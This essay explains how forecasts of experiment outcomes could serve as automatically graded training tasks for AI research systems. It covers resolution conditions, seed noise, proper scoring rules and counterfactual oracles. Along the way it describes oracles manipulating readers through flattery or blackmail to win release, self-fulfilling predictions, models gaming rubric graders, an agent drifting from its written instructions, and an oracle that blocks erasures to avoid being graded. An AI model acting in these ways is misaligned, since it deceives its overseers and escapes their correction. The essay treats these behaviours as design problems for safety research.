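# Predicting Experimental Outcomes as a Research Task That Grades Itself

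## Why research is hard to grade and an experiment forecast is not

An experiment forecast is a prediction, stated as a number or a probability, of what a fully specified experiment will measure. A chemist makes one by writing down the expected yield before starting a reaction, and a language model makes one by predicting a training run's final score from its description. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), a paper on predicting training runs, lists earlier work in which language models made such forecasts: which of two research ideas would score higher, how studies in neuroscience and social science turned out, and what score a new method would reach.

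Many AI companies plan to automate safety research, according to the blog post *Training AI to do alignment research*. The usual way to make an AI system good at a task is to train it on graded attempts, but nobody can quickly and reliably judge whether a piece of research is good. An experiment forecast is a piece of research small enough to grade, because someone can run the experiment and a program can compare the result with the prediction.

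### What training on outcomes needs

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, a grader gives it a numerical score (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. This works well for mathematics and programming because a program can compare an answer with a known solution. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that developers have turned to rubrics for open-ended tasks. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria; a second language model checks the answer against them one by one and combines the results into a score. The score therefore depends strongly on the quality of that second model.

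The procedure needs a stopping point as well as an answer and a score. An episode is one unit of training or use. It ends when the system's answer is scored, and nothing that happens afterward affects that score. Short episodes are practical, since a laboratory can't wait ten years for a reward, but they also matter for safety. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes an "incentivized episode", the period beyond which training puts no direct pressure on a model to care about consequences. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, that period can't exceed six months, because nothing that happened later could have changed the model, and it may be far shorter. Keeping the period short removes one source of long-range goals but leaves others. Carlsmith notes that a model with a goal extending past the episode might, in some cases, earn more reward within it than a model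 without one.

### Late effects, divided experts and pleased graders

A grader can score a mathematics answer in seconds, but it can take years for other people to build on a theory and show its worth. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) define a paper's potential impact as its expected new citations per year, summed over all future years. No one can observe that sum while training a model, so they used past citations. From 2.1 million papers published through 2024, they built 720,341 pairs matched by field and date, and trained models to pick the paper with more citations. Training raised the accuracy of their 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 82.7%. For a new idea, though, such a model can only guess how researchers will receive it, and citations record how researchers received a paper, which is different from whether it was right. In *Learning to Ideate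 for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) also train on citations, and observe that most systems for generating ideas learn from qualities that a grader can judge at once, such as novelty and clarity.

Judging a research idea before anyone carries it out can also mislead. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some from human experts and some from a language model. Reviewers scored the ideas before the work and again after it. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher in the end. A system rewarded at the idea stage would have been rewarded for promise that the work did not bear out.

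Experts also disagree about finished work. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%, compared with the 35% expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. Each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. Some of the disagreements were over borderline cases, and a more lenient count lowers the rate to 16%. The committees disagreed more about the top papers. They picked 29 and 25 for special prominence, and only three were on both lists. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) revisits an earlier run of the experiment, which had similar results. The committees disagreed on 43 of 166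 papers, and their average scores correlated at 0.55.

Safety research is no easier to grade. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to compare research proposals and estimated their agreement at 53% before discussion, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion and a filter for strong confidence, and to 77% when they kept only pairs with a wide gap in scores. On those easier pairs, the best language model they tested matched the human preference 60% of the time.

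The remaining difficulty is that a system can learn to raise its grader's scores without doing better research. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write better research plans. Carrying out every plan would have been slow and expensive, so a frozen copy of the same model graded the plans against requirements taken from published papers. Machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons, although they more often found them less feasible. After about 120 training steps, however, the grader's scores kept rising while those of a stronger outside model began to diverge, and the plans filled up with superfluous detail. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100. They could tell where to stop because a stronger grader existed, and they point out that a developer training the strongest model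 of its day would not have one.

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, lists several problems with grading research: sycophancy (the output appeals to the grader's biases), reward hacking (the system cheats to get a good score) and cluelessness (people cannot tell what to think of the output). A commenter on *Training AI to do alignment research\* worries about work that is subtly bad and hard to tell from good work. How much this matters depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith is most hopeful about research judged by whether a clear number improves, fairly hopeful about ordinary empirical science, and least hopeful about conceptual work that people can check only by thinking about it. Forecasting an experiment's result is one step of ordinary empirical science, and it is scored with a clear number.

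### Oracles and their readers

An oracle is an AI system that can act only by answering questions. This restriction probably makes a weak system safe, but Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, explain why it may fail for a strong one. People act on the answers, so a capable enough oracle could gain influence through flattery, bribery or blackmail, or through an answer that quietly sets off a chain of events useful to it.

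In Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, the oracle receives a question and picks one output from a list. At least one output on the list eventually leads to the oracle's release, and release brings the highest possible reward, so a reward-maximising oracle picks that output. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that such an output exists because they want to cover the worst case. A design that holds up against an arbitrarily clever oracle should also hold up against a less clever one.

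A milder version of the worry does not involve escape. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) considers an oracle programmed to favour the answer most likely to come true. Given enough freedom of phrasing, it may produce a self-confirming prediction, worded so that readers' actions make it come true. People who ask about future dangers generally hope instead for a warning that prevents them.

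Research advice is hard to grade because a plan does nothing until someone reads it, and the same readers usually grade it. Armstrong and O'Rourke faced this problem when they considered asking an AI oracle which research project on a list is most likely to succeed. If a funder backs only the recommended project, there is nothing to compare it with. They suggest also funding a project chosen at random and rewarding the oracle by how much better its own choice did, with people judging the difference if necessary. People still read the oracle's answer before it receives the reward.

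Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, earns reward only in episodes in which no human sees the answer. In those episodes, a random event called an erasure hides the answer from people and sends it to an automatic grader. This works only for questions that a machine can grade without human help. That rules out requests like "Write a good research plan," but questions like "What will this experiment measure?" seem much more suitable.

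### Sixteen changes to a training recipe

Suppose someone proposes sixteen changes to the recipe used to train a small language model of about 100 million parameters, such as changes to its architecture, data or learning-rate schedule. A forecaster predicts how much each change will lower the validation loss, and there is enough computing time to try three. This set-up follows *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested forecasters on pools of sixteen changes.

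A language model assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. Its loss measures how little probability it gave to what actually came, and the validation loss is that measure on text held back from training, so that memorising the training data doesn't help. Wang and colleagues express it in bits per byte. A model that gave every actual next byte of text a probability of one half would score 1 bit per byte, and lower is better. The gain from a change is then

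g = b − ℓ,

where b is the loss under the reference recipe and ℓ the loss under the changed one. Suppose the reference scores 1.000 and the forecaster predicts a gain of 0.010 for the first change. The run comes in at 0.992. The gain was 0.008, the forecast was off by 0.002, and no one had to form an opinion about anything. Because a recipe can give slightly different results from run to run, Wang and colleagues ask for the median gain.

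Those figures are invented, but this case is real. Nanochat, a small open-source language model, uses Muon as its optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training). One proposed change replaced Muon with a variant. A simple statistical method, which averaged the results of similar changes to other models, predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte. A language model without access to experimental records predicted a worsening of 0.035, and the run showed a worsening of 0.036.

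The example covers two steps of research, predicting what each change will do and choosing which three to run. It leaves out inventing the sixteen changes and deciding that validation loss on this text was worth lowering. A benchmark called *rTaste* (2026) similarly separates predicting results from judging what is worth pursuing. An AI agent commits to five experiments, gives the probability of a registered event in each, and separately ranks the five by how worth pursuing they are. According to the instructions, this ranking need not match the order of the probabilities. Running the experiments shows whether each event occurred, but not whether the experiments were worth pursuing.

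### Training the forecaster, choosing runs and replacing them

People put forecasts like these to three uses that are easy to run together.

A developer can train the forecaster. In the example, the developer would run all sixteen changes, score the forecasts and adjust the model based on the scores. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a forecaster trained on records of past machine-learning programs and their results. Wang and colleagues instead gave their forecasters past experiments in the prompt, without changing the models' weights.

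A researcher or a program can also use the forecasts to decide which changes to test. In this case, they test only the three changes with the highest predicted gains. They can't check the other thirteen forecasts against results, so they won't discover whether the forecaster wrongly dismissed a change.

A forecast can also replace the experiment. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of experimental judgement, argues that a researcher who can accurately predict an experiment's outcome doesn't need to run it, and can use the computing time for experiments whose outcomes are uncertain. The savings could be large. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a model to propose better recipes, and calculated that a typical training schedule would require 25,600 proposals. Testing them at 45 GPU-hours each would take 1,152,000 GPU-hours and cost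 more than $16 million. They used a language model's forecasts as the reward instead.

Later results give a good reason to keep the uses apart. As training went on, the proposing model increasingly proposed changes that the forecaster overrated. When the forecaster had only a fixed set of past results to draw on, its accuracy at ranking pairs of new proposals fell from 72% to 37%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. When Lin and colleagues periodically ran some of the most highly rated proposals and gave the forecaster the results, its accuracy at the same late stage was 61%. The forecasts could replace most of the runs, as long as the forecaster kept receiving new results from real ones.

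In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five recent models to predict the effect of 269 ideas on machine-learning tasks. Predictions from the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, accounted for about half of the variance in outcomes. They conclude that such predictions can already help decide which ideas to test first, but cannot yet replace the experiments.

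The safety argument borrowed from the counterfactual oracle most naturally covers the first use, training, where a program can score a forecast before anyone sees it. Choosing runs is different because the forecasts then affect what happens next. It is unclear whether training a system on forecasts is safer than asking it for research directly, and whether any of that safety would remain once people start relying on the answers. It is also unclear how much of research the forecasts cover. If most of the difficulty lies in thinking up the sixteen changes, or in knowing which loss is worth lowering, most of the work would remain even with a perfect forecaster.

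## What it takes for an experiment to resolve without a person

Automatic resolution means running an experiment, measuring its result and comparing that with the forecast without human judgment. Grading a forecast about a training recipe takes one subtraction, but only because someone has already settled the exact code, the data, the measure of success and the length of the run. People still do much of the work, but they do it before the forecast is made, so nobody has to decide afterward whether the forecaster was right.

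### Six conditions

An experiment resolves automatically when all of the following hold.

1. A program can carry out the experiment from its description. "Try a better optimiser" is too vague. The description has to consist of code, settings and data, and has to name the hardware if the hardware affects the result.
2. Someone has fixed the metric in advance, including the test data and the number of runs that go into it. With several reasonable metrics to choose from afterward, a grader could make almost any forecast look good.
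3. A program takes the measurement. It can compute a loss or count passed tests, but it can't reliably tell whether an explanation is insightful.
4. The experiment ends within the episode, in time for the score.
5. The forecaster commits to its forecast before the run, and the forecast stays sealed until a program has scored it. Sealing stops the forecaster from revising its answer as results come in. It also stops anyone running the experiment from adjusting it to match.
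6. A rule written beforehand says what happens to failed runs and ties.

The code also has to be final before the forecaster sees it, because a later edit would make it a different experiment. And the forecaster mustn't be able to look up the answer. Wang and colleagues tested forecasters on experiments they had already run, and withheld the outcome and all data from after the run. They also barred web searches and told the model not to infer anything from the candidates' names or order.

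### Five minutes of training

*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) is a loop that meets most of these conditions. An AI agent runs experiments overnight on a single GPU, using a simplified version of Nanochat, which Karpathy also wrote. The agent edits train.py, which holds the model, the optimiser and the training procedure. It must not edit prepare.py, because that file holds the data preparation and the evaluation. A person writes the agent's instructions in plain English in program.md.

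Autoresearch doesn't ask for forecasts, but one would fit naturally between the agent's edit and the training run. Suppose the best version so far has a validation loss of 0.998 bits per byte, the starting point in *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) for comparing a team of agents with Karpathy's single agent. The agent reads the current code and makes a change, such as raising the learning rate. In the *Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026) variant, it also gives a one-sentence hypothesis, but the change is kept or discarded based only on the loss. To add a forecast, a program would save a copy of the edited file, show it to the forecaster, and store the reply, say 0.995, where neither the forecaster nor the agent could alter it. Training would then run for five minutes, excluding start-up, and the evaluation code would compute the new loss. If the loss were 0.996, the forecast would be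 off by 0.001.

The loop then compares the results itself. Since 0.996 is lower than 0.998, it keeps the change and continues from there. Otherwise it would have restored the old file. Karpathy expects about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 a night. All of them could yield graded forecasts, including those the loop discards.

The five-minute limit saves time and lets the program compare runs whatever the agent changes, even the size of the model. But a faster machine gets through more training in five minutes, so results from different machines aren't comparable, and a forecast of 0.995 means little without the name of the machine. The limit also changes the question slightly, because an edit can win by making each training step faster, even if the model learns no more from each step.

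An instruction to leave the evaluation alone is weaker than a program that enforces it. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026) adapted the loop to combine 23 professional forecasters' predictions of euro-area growth into one. The agent could edit a single script, and a program could detect changes elsewhere and count them as failed experiments. Other rules existed only as written instructions, including to look for a better way to tune one particular method and not to combine it with others. In the most successful of three searches, the agent drifted away from tuning and built a different method based on rankings. Shin concludes that written instructions don't bind an agent the way code does.

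The same searches show how a fixed metric can become less informative with repeated use. Over 661 experiments, the agents kept whatever lowered the error on data through 2016, and all three searches beat the simple average of the predictions on that data. Shin then tried the resulting methods on data from 2017 to 2025, assembled only after the searches had ended. One method's error was 19% lower than the simple average's on the old data but 9% higher on the new data. A forecast about the old data would have resolved without trouble, but the error it predicted would have been a poor guide to performance on other data.

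### Results smaller than the noise

A training run depends on random numbers, which a program generates from a starting value called a seed. Changing the seed changes the model's initial weights and often the order of the data, so the same code gives slightly different losses. Wang and colleagues trained each of five reference recipes for small language models with three seeds and found standard deviations between 0.0034 and 0.0057 bits per byte. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) reports a much larger spread, 0.038, for five-minute autoresearch runs on a Mac, probably because a Mac completes far less training in that time.

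Noise of this size matters even for the invented change that gained 0.008 when the forecaster had predicted 0.010. If a single run has a standard deviation of 0.005, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.007. The change's average effect could therefore be 0.010, as forecast, or zero.

The direct repair is to repeat the runs. With n seeds for each recipe, the standard error of the difference is

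SE = σ√(2/n),

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. For a true difference δ to be twice its standard error, each recipe needs n = 8σ²/δ² runs. With σ = 0.005, a difference of 0.010 takes two runs of each recipe, but a difference of 0.002 takes 50. At $127 a run, a typical cost in Wang and colleagues' collection, those 100 runs would cost $12,700. On the Mac, even a difference of 0.010 would take 116 runs of each recipe, or about 19 hours in all.

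Repeating runs doesn't help if the test has too few questions. When a program compares two versions of a system by the share of questions they answer correctly, the smallest difference it can resolve is about √(v/m), where m is the number of questions and v is roughly the share that only one version answers correctly. In the runs for *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), v was between about 0.03 and 0.2. At v = 0.1, a test of 100 questions can resolve a difference of about three percentage points, and resolving a difference of one point takes about 1,000 questions.

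Some systems repeat only the doubtful runs. Gao and colleagues require a second seed before their agents accept an improvement that falls within the measured noise. This is sensible in a search, but it would bias the grading of forecasts toward "no improvement", because it rechecks useless changes that had a lucky run but not good changes that had an unlucky one. Graders also need to know why a run happened. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), an AI agent sometimes re-ran an unchanged program only to gauge the noise, and three of the 46 iterations marked as discarded in the log were such re-runs.

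A repair that takes less computing is to allow a third outcome, "no detectable difference". *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) compares modified language models with three runs of an unmodified one. When a modification has only one run, the paper counts its result as different if it is more than two standard deviations from the baseline average, or about 0.004 on the benchmark score. Using single runs saves a lot of computing, but three baseline runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the noise follows a bell curve and the true average and standard deviation are known, about one in 20 modifications that do nothing would be expected to cross the threshold by luck. If both are estimated from three runs, the expected number rises to four or five. The study's two strongest modifications had three runs each, so their results don't depend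 on the single-run rule.

### Vague ideas and broken runs

Two programmers who read the same loose description may write different experiments. To see how often this happens, Bansal and colleagues had two language models each carry out the same 66 ideas. For 58 of the ideas, the two results differed by less than a quarter of the standard deviation of effects on that task, including 25 where the scores were identical. Some of the other eight were open-ended, such as ideas that didn't say which extra data to use.

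The fix is to attach the code to the idea and forecast the result of running that code. Someone then has to write code for every idea, including ideas that nobody will run, and the forecast has to account for the programmer's mistakes as well as the idea. Including the code does seem to help the forecaster, since the three strongest models predicted less accurately when Bansal and colleagues left the code changes out of the prompt. Anyone who wants a forecast of the idea itself could have several programmers implement it and take the median result, at several times the cost.

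Crashes cause a similar problem. According to *karpathy/autoresearch*, a set of notes on the loop, the agent should try a few times to fix a crash, then give up, and never ask a human. But a fix changes the code that the forecaster saw, so the clean solution is to record the original version as a crash and ask for a new forecast of the repaired one.

It is less clear how to score a crash. Bansal and colleagues dropped 19 of their 288 ideas because a run failed or a model gave no usable prediction. Dropping failures is simple, but a forecaster then gets no credit for foreseeing one. In an environment that measured how fast a model generates text, Wang and colleagues instead gave disqualified set-ups a speed of zero. This makes failure part of the outcome being forecast, but they asked for a median, which can hide it. A change with a 30% chance of scoring zero and a 70% chance of a speed-up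 still has a positive median gain, so a good forecast may not reveal the risk of failure.

It would be better to ask separately for the chance that the run finishes and for the result if it does, though this requires a second forecast and a careful definition of "finishes". Bansal and colleagues describe one kind of failure in which a model gave its code a time limit, training stopped early, and the code fell back on a trivial prediction. A program that only checked for a score would have recorded this as a success.

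Ties are easier to resolve. Autoresearch keeps a change only if it lowers the loss, so an equal loss counts as no improvement. Forecasts can follow the same rule, so a forecast that a change will lower the loss counts as wrong if the loss is equal.

### Results that need interpretation

In Shin's searches, a program measured each script's error, so a forecast of the error could resolve automatically. A forecast that the agent would find a better way of tuning the method could not, because someone had to read the log to see whether a script was still tuning the original method or doing something else.

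One fix is to substitute a question that a program can answer, though this may measure the wrong thing. Another is to have a language model judge the result using a rubric. The forecaster can't sway this grader, because the grader sees the experiment's output but not the forecast. Over many rounds of training, though, the forecaster will learn to predict the grader's quirks along with the result. A person could also judge the result without seeing the forecast, but resolution would no longer be automatic, and each result might need several judges because experts often disagree about finished work.

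### Fresh runs, robots and published papers

New experiments run in software are the easiest source of outcomes. The result doesn't exist until the program produces it, so no forecaster can have read it. Failures also go into the log along with successes. The drawback is computing time. Wang and colleagues' 2,653 records took 171,862 hours on H100s, a type of data-centre GPU, about 65 hours each.

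A robotic laboratory could extend this to chemistry and biology. A program sends a recipe to machines that mix, heat and measure samples, and then reads the result from an instrument. A chemist's forecast of a yield could then resolve much as a forecast of a validation loss does. But physical materials make the conditions harder to meet. A written recipe may leave out things that affect a reaction, such as room humidity or the age of a reagent, and a blocked tube may spoil a sample without producing an error message. Many instruments also return a signal, such as a spectrum, rather than the yield itself. The experiment resolves automatically only if software can work out the yield without a chemist looking at the spectrum, and any errors in the software become part of the result. People can still refill and clean the machines, as long as they don't decide which runs count.

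Published papers offer many more outcomes for much less money, and benchmarks such as BrainBench in neuroscience and SciPredict in the natural sciences draw on them. A program can hide a paper's result, collect a prediction and check it against the result. This only imitates automatic resolution, because people have already chosen the question, run the experiment, interpreted the measurements and decided that the result was worth publishing.

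Each of those decisions can affect what a forecaster learns. Experiments that found nothing are less likely to be published, so a forecaster can do well by learning what gets published. Researchers also usually write the final description of an experiment after they know the result, and the wording may reveal it. The paper may even have been in the model's training data. Shin raises this worry about the later economic data, which can be in the language model's memory even when they are kept out of the agent's files.

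Published results have the advantage that no forecast can influence them, but they can't settle a question nobody has tried to answer. If a system proposes a new experiment, someone or something still has to run it.

### Small experiments in place of large ones

If an experiment takes a year, sealing a model's forecast and waiting for the result is a reasonable way to find out how good the model was at forecasting. But the developer will probably have replaced the model by then. Starting a new experiment every week would provide steady results after the first year, but it would be expensive, and each result would still arrive a year after its forecast. Training on these results would also require year-long episodes, which would give up the safety advantage of short ones.

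When an experiment is too large or slow, the usual solution is to run a smaller, faster one. Fortune (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that agents can work on any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate, or that has a more efficient proxy "such as training a smaller network". Autoresearch already does this to some extent, because its five-minute training runs produce language models that few people need. A forecast about the small experiment resolves even if the large one would give a different result. But the small experiment is useful for the large one only if changes rank in roughly the same order in both.

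The evidence is discouraging for changes to a model's architecture. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* updates a 2021 study of proposed changes to the Transformer, the standard design for language models. In models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, most changes still did not transfer, but two had effects clearly larger than the noise. Both alter attention, the mechanism by which the model weighs earlier words. QK-Norm rescales the vectors that attention compares, and Softpick replaces the function that turns the comparisons into weights.

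Results can also fail to carry over between models of similar size. The statistical method that was wrong about the Muon variant on Nanochat used only results from other set-ups, all with models of roughly 100 to 190 million parameters. Wang and colleagues measured how well its ranking of changes matched the real one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The method scored 0.71 on one set-up but −0.17 on Nanochat, and averaged 0.36 over five. This was partly because the starting recipes differed, so changes that looked similar could differ in practice.

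Gao and colleagues had more success using one dataset as a stand-in for many. Their agents improved a method for predicting how mutations affect proteins, using one of 217 sets of laboratory measurements. On that set, the rank correlation between predictions and measurements rose from 0.747 to 0.840. They then applied the unchanged method to all 217 sets, where the average correlation rose from 0.657 to 0.700, a gain about half as large. On a different metric, the average squared error, the new method was slightly worse than the old one.

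A ranking is unlikely to carry over to a larger model if it is mostly noise, and rankings are more likely to be mostly noise later in a search. In a later stage of Gao and colleagues' five-minute training runs, the agents accepted seven improvements that together lowered the loss by only 0.0047, and one of the seven was a recalibration of the starting version for noise. Changes with such small effects could easily rank differently in a larger model. A program can check whether a ranking carries over, without help, by running a sample of changes at both sizes and correlating the two rankings. But this takes some of the large runs that the small ones were meant to replace, and if the differences are close to the noise, it takes several seeds of each.

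## Scoring a forecast that nobody reads

The simplest way to stop an oracle from manipulating its readers is to delete every answer before anyone sees it. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that this is safe but useless, because nobody learns anything and the oracle has no incentive to answer well. Their counterfactual oracle stays useful because only a few of its answers are erased.

### The erasure event

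Suppose someone asks the oracle about a measurable quantity F, such as a share price in three months or the validation loss of a training run, and it answers with a number o. An erasure, written E, then happens with some small probability. Usually it doesn't happen. The episode then ends with a reward of zero, and people read the answer only afterward. If the erasure does happen, nobody ever reads the answer. A program stores it, waits for the value of F, and gives the oracle a score S(F, o). With I_E equal to 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't, one formula covers both cases:

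R = I_E S(F, o).

If the chance of an erasure is 5%, an answer could persuade readers to release the oracle only in the other 95% of episodes, which give no reward. An oracle that maximizes reward therefore gains nothing from persuasion. This argument assumes that nobody can tamper with the grading program and that the oracle maximizes only the current episode's reward. Whether training would produce such an oracle is a separate question. The argument also assumes that the oracle can't influence whether an erasure happens. When the score is a penalty for error, an erasure can only lower the oracle's score, so an oracle with that influence would try to prevent erasures and avoid being graded.

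### Scores that reward honesty

The design needs a score that is highest, on average, when the oracle reports what it believes. A formula with this property is a proper scoring rule. Armstrong and O'Rourke define it for numbers: the best answer has to be the expected value of F. They build such rules from any smooth curve g that bends upward everywhere:

S_g(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o).

This is the height, at F, of the straight line that touches the curve at o. If the forecaster expects F to average m, its expected score is the height of that line at m. Each such line lies below the curve except where it touches, so the forecaster does best by answering m, which gives the line that touches the curve at m. With g(o) = o², the formula becomes F² − (F − o)². The forecaster can't change F², so it can only improve its score by reducing the squared error.

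The same rule works for probabilities if F is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't. For an event with a probability of 0.7, a forecast of p has an expected squared error of

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.7)².

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the expected squared error is 0.21 at the honest forecast of 0.7 and 0.25 at either 0.5 or 0.9. The 0.21 that remains at the honest forecast comes from the event's own uncertainty. Scoring by the plain distance between forecast and outcome would be a mistake here because it would reward claiming certainty. The expected distance is 0.42 at a forecast of 0.7 but only 0.30 at a forecast of 1. For a quantity like a loss, though, plain distance is the right penalty if the developer wants forecasts of the median, as Wang and colleagues did, while squared error encourages forecasts of the mean.

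Many scoring formulas are proper, but some produce better forecasters than others when used for training. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight language model on 7,076 questions about news events, separately with each of five proper rules. One was squared error. Another was the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and so penalizes confident mistakes heavily. On 965 new questions, the model's average squared error fell from 0.186 before training to 0.165 with either of these rules, but only to 0.173 with a rule that gives most weight to forecasts near 0.5. The model's probabilities matched actual frequencies best after training with the logarithmic rule. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so the smaller differences may be due to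 chance.

The training algorithm can also interfere with the scoring rule. Some algorithms sample several answers to each question and divide the rewards by their spread. Turtel and colleagues left out the division because it would make the strength of the training signal depend on which forecasts the model sampled. They also dropped a common penalty for drifting away from the original model, because it would keep the model similar to the original even where that made its forecasts less accurate.

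The counterfactual oracle's best answer now follows. Its expected reward is the chance of an erasure, which it can't change, times its expected score when an erasure happens. With a proper scoring rule it maximises this by answering

o = E(F | E).

The first E here means "expected value" and the second is the erasure, so the answer is the average value we should expect for F if nobody reads the forecast. Nobody sees the answer o in an erasure, so the choice of o can't affect that value, and E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every o. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this as two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The reward depends only on the second copy, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the first.

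### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecast, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i, so the twentieth makes 6. If investors and customers do see it, the profit becomes

0.7b + 0.6x,

where b is the profit the company would have made anyway and x is the forecast. A published forecast of 6 for the twentieth company raises its profit to 7.8.

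Suppose the designers scored the forecasts that people read. For the twentieth company, a forecast of 6 would be too low, and so would 7.8, because publishing 7.8 raises the profit to 8.88. A published forecast x is correct only if x = 0.7b + 0.6x, which gives 0.4x = 0.7b, or x = 1.75b. For this company, that is 10.5. The network would then get a perfect score for a forecast 75% above the profit the company would have made if no forecast had been published.

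The counterfactual oracle answers 6. It learned only from erased forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero. On forecasts that people read, its average squared error across the 26 companies was about 19, because it forecast b and the profit was 1.3b. A network with one hidden layer does not plan to manipulate anyone, so the experiment shows what erasure does to the training data but gives little evidence about how a more capable system would behave.

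In this example, the best-scoring published forecast at least comes true. With uncertain events, even that can fail. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI forecasting whether a bank will suffer a run, while readers decide from the forecast whether to withdraw their money. If the AI gives a probability p, the chance of a run becomes

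p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 therefore match the probabilities they produce. The expected squared error is 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9. But if the AI announces a run with complete certainty, the chance of one rises to 0.946 and the expected squared error falls to 0.054, the lowest of any forecast. An AI rewarded for accuracy would announce that a bank run is certain, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that, under fairly mild assumptions, when forecasts influence outcomes, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the resulting probability.

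A counterfactual oracle estimates how likely a bank run would be if the newspaper printed no forecast. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer "describes the wrong world", since anyone reading it knows that someone has read it. In his example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will also see the answer. Announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that figure come true. Rather than let the oracle choose among them, Heitzig proposes that it report a set of values according to a fixed rule. In simple cases, the set is a range from what would happen with no answer to the figure that repeated publishing would reach, which for the twentieth company would be 6 to 10.5. When the answer has no effect on the outcome, the set shrinks to the ordinary estimate. The objection is therefore serious for profits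 and bank runs, but not for a training run whose loss is the same whether or not anyone reads a forecast of it.

### Running the experiment after an erasure

Armstrong and O'Rourke remark that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if people actually test the treatment when the answer is erased before anyone reads it. Without a test, the grader has no result to compare with the answer, and the quality of the answers people do read depends on how well the unread ones are graded.

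For proposed changes to a training recipe, this means running some experiments purely to grade forecasts. If a laboratory requests forecasts for 1,000 changes, and each forecast has a 5% chance of erasure, it would run about 50 of the experiments. At $127 a run, that costs about $6,350 if one run of each is enough and the reference result already exists. People can read the other 950 or so forecasts and use them however they like. But they have to run every experiment that the draw selects, including any that look hopeless.

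One erasure can cover several questions, with their scores added to give the reward, so an oracle could forecast all sixteen changes from the earlier example together. Armstrong and O'Rourke also give a reward for naming the most likely outcome and its probability. A researcher could use it to ask which of the sixteen changes will help most, and with what probability. After an erasure, though, someone would have to run all sixteen to find out which one helped most.

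They add a rule against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If the first oracle predicts that people will do so, its best answer describes a world in which people read the second oracle's forecast. Suppose people always respond to an erasure by publishing another oracle's forecast of 6 for the twentieth company. The first oracle's best answer is then 7.8, which includes the effect of people reading that forecast.

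In the 2019 post *Contest*, Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, entered a procedure that resembles an experiment forecast. A committee asks, "What would happen if the next action is X?" If the prediction is erased unread, people carry out X, and either the consequences are recorded or the committee gives the consequences a numerical score. Otherwise the committee can read the prediction, ask about other actions and then choose one. If X is a change to a training recipe and the consequence is the validation loss, a program can both carry out X and record the loss. The procedure's final step instead asks the oracle to predict what the committee itself would recommend.

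Another entrant suggested using oracles where an answer is profitable and easy to check, and where no person will ever read it. The example was recovering forgotten passwords to bitcoin wallets. A program would paste the oracle's guess into the wallet, and the owner would pay a share of the money inside. A correct password is valuable even if nobody looks at it, because it opens the wallet. The only immediate use of an unread experiment forecast is to train the forecaster, so the benefit has to come later, when people read other forecasts.

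### Drawing the training episodes after the answer

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a similar scheme for supervising machines that make too many decisions for a person to review. In *Human in the counterfactual loop*, a machine that trades assets or operates heavy equipment tosses a biased coin whenever it needs human feedback. If the coin comes up heads, which might happen once in 100,000 tosses, the machine consults a person. In either case, it predicts what the person would say if the coin came up heads, and uses that prediction to decide what to do.

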